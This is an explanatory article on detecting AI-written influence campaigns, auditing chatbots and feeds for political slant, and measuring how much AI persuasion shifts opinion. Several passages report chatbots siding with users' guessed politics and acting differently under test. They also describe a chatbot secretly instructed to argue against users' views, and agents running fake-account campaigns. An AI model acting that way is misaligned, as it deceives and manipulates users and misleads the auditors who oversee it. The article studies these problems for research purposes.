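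They also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Every detector failed there. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones by the meaning detector's measure, so the campaign no longer stood out. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that the same could happen on real platforms as more people write with AI. The coordination method depends on ordinary users differing from one another, an assumption that *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes as central to detecting inauthentic behavior.

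In the simulation, some ordinary channels also began repeating the campaign's message after seeing its posts, and the detector flagged many of them as members of the campaign. In one pair of runs, 11 of about 65 wrongly flagged channels had picked up the message this way. A detector that looks only at content can't distinguish a planted account from a person the campaign has convinced. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at each account's history and at who influenced whom. The order of events matters most, because planted accounts should have the message before the people they persuade.

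### Judging a single text

Software for detecting machine-written text mostly works in one of two ways. Some detectors learn from thousands of examples that people have labeled as human or machine. Others use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to choose likely words, so an unusually predictable text may have come from a machine.

Both kinds of detector make mistakes, and their error rates depend on the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared Open Pangram, which learned from examples, with Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is. Open Pangram gave fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university websites but more on commercial ones. On a benchmark of non-English texts, Binoculars caught only about 15% of those written by machines.

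Short texts are especially hard to classify because they contain so little evidence. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used a detector that distinguishes human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with about 90% accuracy. However, they excluded LinkedIn posts of fewer than 50 words, and a typical comment in an online argument is shorter than that.

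A high score from a detector is also weak grounds for accusing one person. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI. The review was unfinished when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. Even a perfectly accurate score could not show whether the author generated the story or used a chatbot to correct the grammar of a finished draft, if the detector treats both as AI writing. The podcast study of "delve" suggests that people also pick up chatbots' vocabulary, so some features that detectors look for may spread to unaided writing.

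### Estimating the share in a whole collection

A detector that is unreliable for one text can still give a good estimate for a million, because researchers can measure its error rates and correct for them. Let *s* be the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If it flags a share *q* of the collection, the true share of machine-written texts is

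*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 25.4% of a collection, the true share of machine-written texts is (0.254 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 24%, though we still don't know which texts those are.

Researchers estimate the false-positive rate *f* by running the detector on texts from before ChatGPT, when nearly every flag must have been a false alarm. This placebo test only works if human writing has not changed much since then.

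*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a collection of texts is AI-written, without classifying each text. The method compares the collection's words with those typical of human and of machine writing, and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. On text from before ChatGPT, it wrongly attributed 1.5% of consumer complaints and 2% to 3% of corporate press releases to AI. Its estimate for United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% of the text in early 2023 to 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024, well above those error rates.

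Growth seemed to level off in 2024, and Liang and colleagues could not tell whether people had stopped adopting AI or newer models had become harder to detect. Growth across the web as a whole has since accelerated. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used a version of the correction above that allows error rates to vary with language, length and type of website. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

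| Kind of text | Date | Estimated AI share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| US consumer complaints about finance | August 2024 | 17.7% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| All web pages | August 2026 | About 24% of pages | Visokay and colleagues |
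| .com pages | August 2026 | 29.5% of pages | Visokay and colleagues |
| .gov pages | August 2026 | 5.8% of pages | Visokay and colleagues |

The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because one counts text and the other counts pages. The web figures also cover only pages that Common Crawl could reach and that had at least 500 characters of text, so they are weak evidence about short comments.

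### Why machine-written text is weak evidence of a campaign

People with no part in any influence operation now use AI to write complaints to banks, job ads and announcements of UN projects. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts in 2026.

Machine-written text becomes weaker evidence of a campaign as more ordinary users write with AI. Suppose a campaign writes 90% of its posts with AI. If only 1% of ordinary posts are machine-written, finding that a post is machine-written multiplies the odds that it came from the campaign by 90. If 40% of ordinary posts are machine-written, that factor, called the likelihood ratio, falls to 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. A ratio of 2.25 is some evidence, but if campaign posts are rare, the post still probably came from an ordinary user.

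Ordinary people who start writing with AI can also begin to resemble paid promoters. Wu and colleagues scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts for signs of AI and compared the fifth of authors who used it most with the fifth who used it least. The heavy users posted more often, wrote longer posts and asked readers to share in 5.6% of posts, compared with 2.2% for the light users. Authors whose AI use rose over time also posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period than in the first. When an account's owner starts writing with AI, an investigator might see a sudden increase in posts, a smoother style and more appeals to share, and wrongly suspect that someone has bought the account.

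The normal amount of machine-written text depends on the platform and the subject. Politics made up 1.6% of the heavy users' LinkedIn posts, against 5.9% for the light users. If the same is true elsewhere, a surge of machine-written posts about a local political dispute would be more surprising than a surge of machine-written career advice. The baseline has to come from similar discussions on the same platform, because no single rate of AI use applies to every discussion.

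### Combining text with timing, users and topics

A group of posts can be more informative than any one of them. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, November 2026) describes a method that scores individual messages with a detector, then adds up the results by time, user and topic to find "micro-campaigns", which are clusters of machine-written messages on one subject.

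Grimme first used GPT to write messages and placed them in streams of real posts. RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify text, was the best detector he tried. In these artificial tests, the combined method recovered clear patterns of campaign activity. He then applied the method to social media data from the 2024 American presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time periods and new topics.

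The artificial tests are stronger evidence that the method works than the election results are that any particular campaign existed. The researcher knew which messages he had planted in the tests, but he had no such list for the election data. Many unconnected chatbot users may also write about the same debate on the same evening, which could look like coordination.

The result depends heavily on how much ordinary people use AI to write posts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and it flags 30 of 50 posts on a topic in one hour. If ordinary people never used AI, we would expect about 5 flags, and 30 would almost never occur by chance. If they used AI for 40% of their posts, we would expect 21 flags, and a little under 1% of such hours would have 30 or more. An election produces thousands of combinations of topic and hour, so dozens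 of them could look like campaigns by chance.

Combining signals is still the right approach, because a campaign is worth investigating only if it is unusual in several ways at once. An investigator should first measure how often machine-written posts cluster in the same way during ordinary weeks. For the tap-water campaign, the most useful finding would be a group of accounts that appeared in January, wrote with AI, posted about little except water and repeated the same claims before other residents did. Each of these traits has an innocent explanation, but few groups of residents would have all four.

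### AI swarms and the first agent-run campaigns

In the campaigns discussed so far, people decide what the accounts should do. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, could take over some of those decisions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of such agents that work together with some autonomy to influence people. The agents keep identities or roles over time, use shared information and adapt to how people react.

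A million machine-written posts are not a swarm, and neither are fake accounts that repost messages from a central source on a fixed schedule, however many there are. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish four levels of automation.

| Level | What the AI does | How much people direct it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | People run the campaign |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains many distinct identities that spread related messages | People still make most decisions |
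| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to reactions | People supervise less |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | People supervise little |

They treat the top level as speculative. In October 2026 they wrote that there was "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with AI supplying volume and translation, and people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts.

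A few weeks earlier, on September 18, *The New York Times* had reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel were running influence campaigns with hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok on their own and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The campaigns were crude, but American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

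The two sources are compatible. Agents that open accounts and coordinate posts with little supervision do much more than draft text for a human operator, but they do not necessarily adapt to their audience or revise their own goals. Hundreds of crude agents also fall short of a fully autonomous swarm working at scale. Schroeder and colleagues' work is therefore not evidence that agents do not run campaigns, and the *Times* report is not evidence that sophisticated swarms are already common.

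The newspaper relied on anonymous American officials and on security researchers, so outsiders cannot easily check how independently the agents worked. At least one company, the Israeli firm IntelEye, disputes its part in the story. It confirmed using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but said that this was defensive research and that it does not run influence campaigns, according to Walla's Hebrew news report *צבא הבוטים החדש* (2026).

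The number of accounts in a campaign is a poor guide to how many people it persuaded. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

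## Testing chatbots and feeds for a deliberate slant

An institution that tunes its own chatbot or feed to favor a view leaves no network of personas to find, so researchers audit the system by testing it systematically from outside to see which way it leans. Audits are good at finding a lean, but showing that anyone intended it is harder, because a chatbot can pick up political leanings in training that its developer never wanted.

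### How to audit a chatbot

The auditor first fixes a list of questions and a way of scoring the answers, so that they can't later keep only the questions that produced scandalous answers. The auditor then asks each question many times, because a chatbot's answers are partly random. If a chatbot takes a certain position in 30% of 50 conversations, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction. A position that never appears in 50 conversations could still appear in about 6% of conversations in the long run.

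Auditors also need to vary the wording and language of their questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites an earlier test in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but only 19% when asked in English. An English-only audit would have missed most of the refusals.

Comparing rival chatbots helps narrow down the cause of a slant. If every company's chatbot leans the same way, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the text they learned from. If only one leans, its developer is worth investigating. Comparing versions of the same chatbot shows when the slant appeared.

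Finally, the auditor has to say what the chatbot leans away from. On climate change the reference might be the scientific consensus, and on abortion it might be a neutral range in the middle of a scale. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used survey answers from American Democrats and Republicans. They measured how far a chatbot's answers were from each party's with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two sets match. Suppose a question has three possible answers:

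| | Support | Neither | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Democrats | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Republicans | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The distance is the average gap between the two running totals of the shares, added from left to right and compared after each answer except the last. For Democrats this gives (|0.6 − 0.7| + |0.9 − 0.9|) / 2 = 0.05. For Republicans it gives (|0.6 − 0.2| + |0.9 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.45, so on this question the chatbot is much closer to Democrats.

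### The answer depends on who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel tested six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the researchers added one sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

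The difference may arise because the models already treat an auditor as a liberal. When asked who was probably posing the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. They picked the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time when asked which one that person wanted to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what causes it. But the shift after one sentence still shows that a standard questionnaire does not measure a fixed political position.

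Timoneda's audit came closer to ordinary use, with 7,500 scripted conversations across six systems. In most of them, a simulated user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda assigned the views at random, so differences in how a system treated users on the same topic can be attributed to those views. Two language models scored the answers. A reply that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as taking no position. On the abortion scale, 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases and 10 means it should be legal in all cases.

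| System | Replies that took no position | Average score of the others, from lowest to highest type of user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. A single bias score would hide differences like this, because a chatbot that never takes a position, one that is always moderate and one that agrees with whoever is asking can all average 5. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives, even though the average position did not change.

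As a check, Timoneda asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all six systems moved toward the user's view. Since they can agree with users, their restraint on abortion probably reflects rules about politics that developers applied during or after training. This doesn't mean that anyone chose the differences in how the systems answer different users. OpenAI's published rules bar its models from having an agenda, and Anthropic publishes scores for even-handedness, but neither company's document covers how to treat a user whose politics the chatbot has guessed. Human raters tend to reward agreeable answers during training, so a chatbot can learn to side with its users without any political instruction.

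### How to audit a feed

Auditors can't question a feed, so they have to observe what it shows to different people. They can open test accounts, some following only left-wing politicians and others only right-wing ones, and record which posts the platform adds. The auditors know exactly what each account has done, so unknown differences in behavior don't distort the comparison. But a scripted account doesn't pause on an argument or click on family photos as a person might, so its feed may be unlike any real person's.

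Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recorded real users' feeds. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Several hundred volunteers ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
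|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm somewhat favored conservative posts and cut posts from news organizations by more than half. The chronological feed is hardly neutral, since it reflects whom people already follow.

To find out whether this mattered, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm had these effects:

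- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities such as immigration and crime (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7).
- They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2).
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these opinions, although about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment as in the other. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who try the algorithm start following conservative activists and keep following them after it is switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the surveys did not capture. Either way, a researcher who only switched the algorithm off could wrongly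 conclude that it had never influenced anyone. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram only switched the algorithm off, and it found no political effects.

These findings don't show that X intended to make its users more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so a system built to find popular posts might have promoted conservative activists because their posts drew reactions. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a study that found the platform's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016. Elon Musk didn't introduce this tilt when he bought the company years later, though he may have kept or strengthened it.

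Researchers can also rerank a feed themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that did this on X without the company's cooperation. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. After three days of ordinary use, a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and for a week the extension either moved such posts down or added more of them.

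Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. Both uncertainty intervals only just exclude zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the changes didn't measurably affect how often people reposted or liked posts. A platform's owner could therefore probably make a similar change without most users noticing or the business suffering much. The experiment doesn't show whether any owner has done so, because Piccardi and colleagues tested their own ranking rather than X's, which Gauthier and colleagues tested.

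### Looking for a sudden break in reach

If a platform secretly starts promoting someone, that person's audience should jump on a particular day. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for such a jump in Musk's own posts on X between January and October 2024. They used a cumulative sum, which adds up how far each day's figure is from the average for the whole period:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − average)

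If a post gets 10 million views a day for three days and 20 million a day for the next three, the average is 15 million a day. The running total of each day's difference from that average, in millions, is −5, −10, −15, −10, −5, 0. The total stops falling and starts rising after the third day, which is when daily views increased.

For Musk the break came around July 13. The researchers then compared him with other prominent political accounts before and after that date.

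| Change after the break | Musk | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

Musk's view counts ended up about 52% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as the others'. But a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump on July 13, and Musk endorsed Trump the same day. The comparison accounts for the general rise in political interest that followed, but not for the extra interest in Musk, who had just become a central figure in the campaign. Retweets also grew faster than views for everyone, which suggests that the people who saw these posts had become keener to share them. But extra promotion to sympathetic users could have had the same effect.

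Other parts of the study are weaker still. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports that a second comparison used only five accounts from each party. Republican accounts gained extra views after the break, but retweets did not differ significantly between the parties. Posts may also be missing, because X had restricted researchers' access to data. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that they cannot know whether X changed its algorithm. A break on a day with no news about the account's owner would be much better evidence, especially if the same analysis found no breaks on other such days.

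### When a state shapes the training data

A chatbot can also lean toward an institution that has no control over it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how the Chinese government's control of newspapers affects American chatbots. They searched a public collection of Chinese web text that developers use for training, looking for passages that matched about 700,000 articles the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

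To test how such text affects a model, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, which anyone can download. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three became more favorable to the Chinese government, especially the one trained on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of those articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered no and called China a democracy.

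Nobody outside the companies can retrain ChatGPT or Claude in this way, so Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages instead. Nine research assistants read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question asked in Chinese and the other to the same question in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50%.

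The pattern also appears across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. The less free a country's media, the more the models favored its government when asked in its own language instead of English. This suggests that the pattern isn't just due to Chinese writers being more positive about China, as they might be even without state control. The researchers later tested GPT-5.5 and found the same pattern, according to the political science site Good Authority. The comparison across countries is only a correlation, and the extra training only approximates what companies do. Together with the matching text, though, these results make state media the most plausible explanation.

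This case falls between a deliberate slant and an accident. The Chinese government set out to influence its own public, and its text then reached American companies that had no wish to spread it. Waight and colleagues believe that the state, too, has so far influenced chatbots unintentionally. The influence would become deliberate if a government began publishing text to train other people's models.

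Recent news can affect a chatbot's answers much faster than training data can. On October 20, 2026, a video falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda group. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The group clearly meant to deceive voters, but it may not have been targeting chatbots.

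### Evidence that a slant is deliberate

The lean in Waight's study looks like a by-product of the training data. It varies with the language of the question and appears in models from rival companies, none of which has an obvious reason to favor the government of Turkmenistan. A deliberate slant should instead match the interests of whoever controls the system. Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case for testing this.

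Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts how users discovered in February 2025 that xAI's standing instructions to Grok had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Training data might make a chatbot speak well of a businessman, but it is very unlikely to make the chatbot suddenly leave its owner and his political ally out of its answers to one embarrassing question. A slant this narrow is much stronger evidence of intent than a mild lean across hundreds of topics.

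A chatbot's written instructions are even better evidence. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a conspiracy theory about a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions on May 14, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish the instructions from then on. xAI thus confirmed that a person had changed the chatbot's politics on purpose, but if the change was unauthorized, the company did not intend it. xAI had blamed an employee in February as well, and outsiders could not check either explanation.

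When a model's instructions are published, outsiders can ask it the same questions under the old instructions and the new ones. If nothing else differs, the instructions must explain any change in the answers. *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, published by The Decoder, describes a similar test in which the newspaper used 41 political questions from a research organization at the University of Chicago. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025).

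The most likely explanation for those mixed results is that xAI meant to move Grok toward Musk's views but had only partial control over the outcome. That month, xAI had told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. Musk had also complained publicly about particular answers. According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his favorite concerns.

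An abrupt change between versions is weaker evidence of a deliberate slant when nobody has said they wanted it. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change by themselves, so a new slant must come from something the developer did. But each release involves thousands of choices about data and ratings, and a change meant to make answers shorter or safer could also affect their politics. An abrupt change is stronger evidence if it affects only one subject, or if it comes hours after the owner complained.

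A company's published rules can also be evidence against a deliberate slant. GPT-5.5 gave liberals strongly liberal answers on abortion but gave strong conservatives moderate ones, which conflicts with OpenAI's stated aim of having no agenda. Unless OpenAI is insincere about that aim, the imbalance is probably a failure of training. Only the company's internal records could show whether it noticed the imbalance and chose to keep it.

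The most useful records would be requests to change the system, guidance to the people who rate answers, and test results from before a release. Such records could also settle disputes about feeds. Graham and Andrejevic mention reports that in 2023 Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts after a post by President Biden did better than his during the Super Bowl. An order to 80 engineers would leave messages, code and witnesses, any of which would be better evidence of intent than another year of view counts.

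### What outside audits miss

A slant that depends on the user is easy to miss because a person who gets a refusal cannot tell from their own conversation that someone else got an answer. Timoneda dealt with this by inventing users with different politics, but those users revealed their views over a few minutes. A chatbot with months of stored conversations about someone's job, religion and health has much more to adapt to, and auditors cannot easily create such histories for thousands of accounts.

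Auditors may also be testing a different product from the one people use. Timoneda accessed the GPT, Claude and Grok models through developer APIs. The consumer versions add their own instructions and filters. The May 2025 change affected the version of Grok that answers posts on X, so an audit of the underlying model would not have found it.

Chatbots can behave differently under test even if nobody designed them to. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the models' answers barely changed when they were told that a university researcher was asking, presumably because they were already answering as if one were. A developer could exploit this to hide a slant by training a model to give balanced answers to political questionnaires. Testing with ordinary-looking conversations makes that harder, as does checking logs that real users agree to share, although those users may not be typical.

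Audits also go out of date. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during a study, without telling anyone. They studied X in the summer of 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so their results don't show how the feed treated either candidate in the final weeks of the 2024 election.

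## Measuring whether the influence was strong enough

A chatbot can have a deliberate slant, and a campaign can run thousands of accounts, without changing what a population thinks. An investigator can check whether an influence effort could explain a shift in opinion by estimating how much change the effort could have produced and comparing that with the observed change.

### The reach calculation

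The estimate is the product of three numbers:

change produced = share of people reached × average effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of adults and raises support for a policy among them by 1 percentage point. If the effect doesn't fade, support in the whole population rises by 0.10 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 points. If polls show a 10-point rise over the same period, the campaign accounts for a hundredth of it.

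The calculation also works in reverse. To produce the whole 10-point rise, the campaign would have had to raise support by 100 points among the people it reached, which is possible only if none of them supported the policy before and all of them did afterwards. An investigator who knows that few people saw the messages can therefore reject some claims about a campaign's effect without knowing exactly how persuasive the messages were.

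*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that researchers have focused too much on how much a message persuades each person who sees it. Most studies show people a message and measure whether their attitudes change, which doesn't measure how many people would have seen it outside the study. One video can easily have a thousand times as many viewers as another, but it is unlikely to be a thousand times as persuasive.

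### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion under nearly ordinary conditions. The researchers built a chatbot app and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the app, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

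For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Change in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
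|---|---|---|
| Share who would vote for $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Average attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to influence users' views on basic income. It raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of its users had not encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to the app for all three groups, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned. Other issues would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations on the app, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

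Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did hear the argument was not much larger, at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Hints are probably a weak form of argument. The covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

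The 1-point effect is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, including the 40% who never saw it mention basic income. Reach in this calculation is therefore the share of adults who use the chatbot. Using only the share who saw it mention basic income would count reach twice. If half of all adults used the chatbot, the covert instruction would move national opinion by about 0.5 points, or just under 2 points at the top of the uncertainty interval.

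Pushing harder would increase the effect but also the risk of discovery. Even with these restrained instructions, users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources.

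These results make the best estimate in the invented tap-water case look too high. Comparing the two provinces suggested that the bottled-water association's campaign raised distrust by 1 point, but only 5% of adults saw any of its posts. If those adults didn't pass the message on, the posts would have had to raise their distrust by 20 points, about as much as the open conversation moved support for basic income. A few posts in a discussion group are unlikely to be as persuasive as a conversation devoted to changing someone's mind. The real effect was probably smaller than 1 point, well within the surveys' sampling error.

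### How much an open argument can do, and for how long

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large the effect per person can be. Nearly 7,000 people had text conversations with AI or human persuaders, without being told which they had. Three of the four experiments concerned British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes.

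The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the message length and speed of a human debater, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Making fewer claims may explain why the covert chatbot did so badly, since it could not make dozens about basic income without being detected.

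Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the same people right after the conversation and again five to ten months later, and found that most of the effect had faded.

| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect lasted. If 10% of adults had such a conversation, average agreement would rise by about 1.3 points at first, but several months later it would be only about 0.2 points above where it started. Even if every adult had one, the average would end up only about 2 points higher. Nobody has yet measured whether people who have many such conversations keep changing their views or soon reach a limit.

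How much of the effect remains depends on when researchers measure it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. To explain a poll taken a year after a campaign, an investigator needs to know how much remains after a year, and few experiments run that long.

The units also have to match. The 21 points in the basic income study are a change in the share of people who support a policy, whereas the 12.9 points here are an average shift along a scale. Someone who moves from 60 to 73 on that scale supports the policy both before and after, so a poll that counts supporters would show no change.

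Effects also vary with the subject. In American trials by Lin and colleagues, a chat of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. That is well below the effects on British policy questions, but larger than the effect of a typical political advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that chatbots outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*.

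But an advertisement can interrupt people who are watching something else, while a chatbot usually reaches only people who start talking to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the cost of the two by considering both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it.

### Writing help that favors one side

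Writing assistants, which suggest the next words as someone types, can influence people who never ask a chatbot about politics. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterward.

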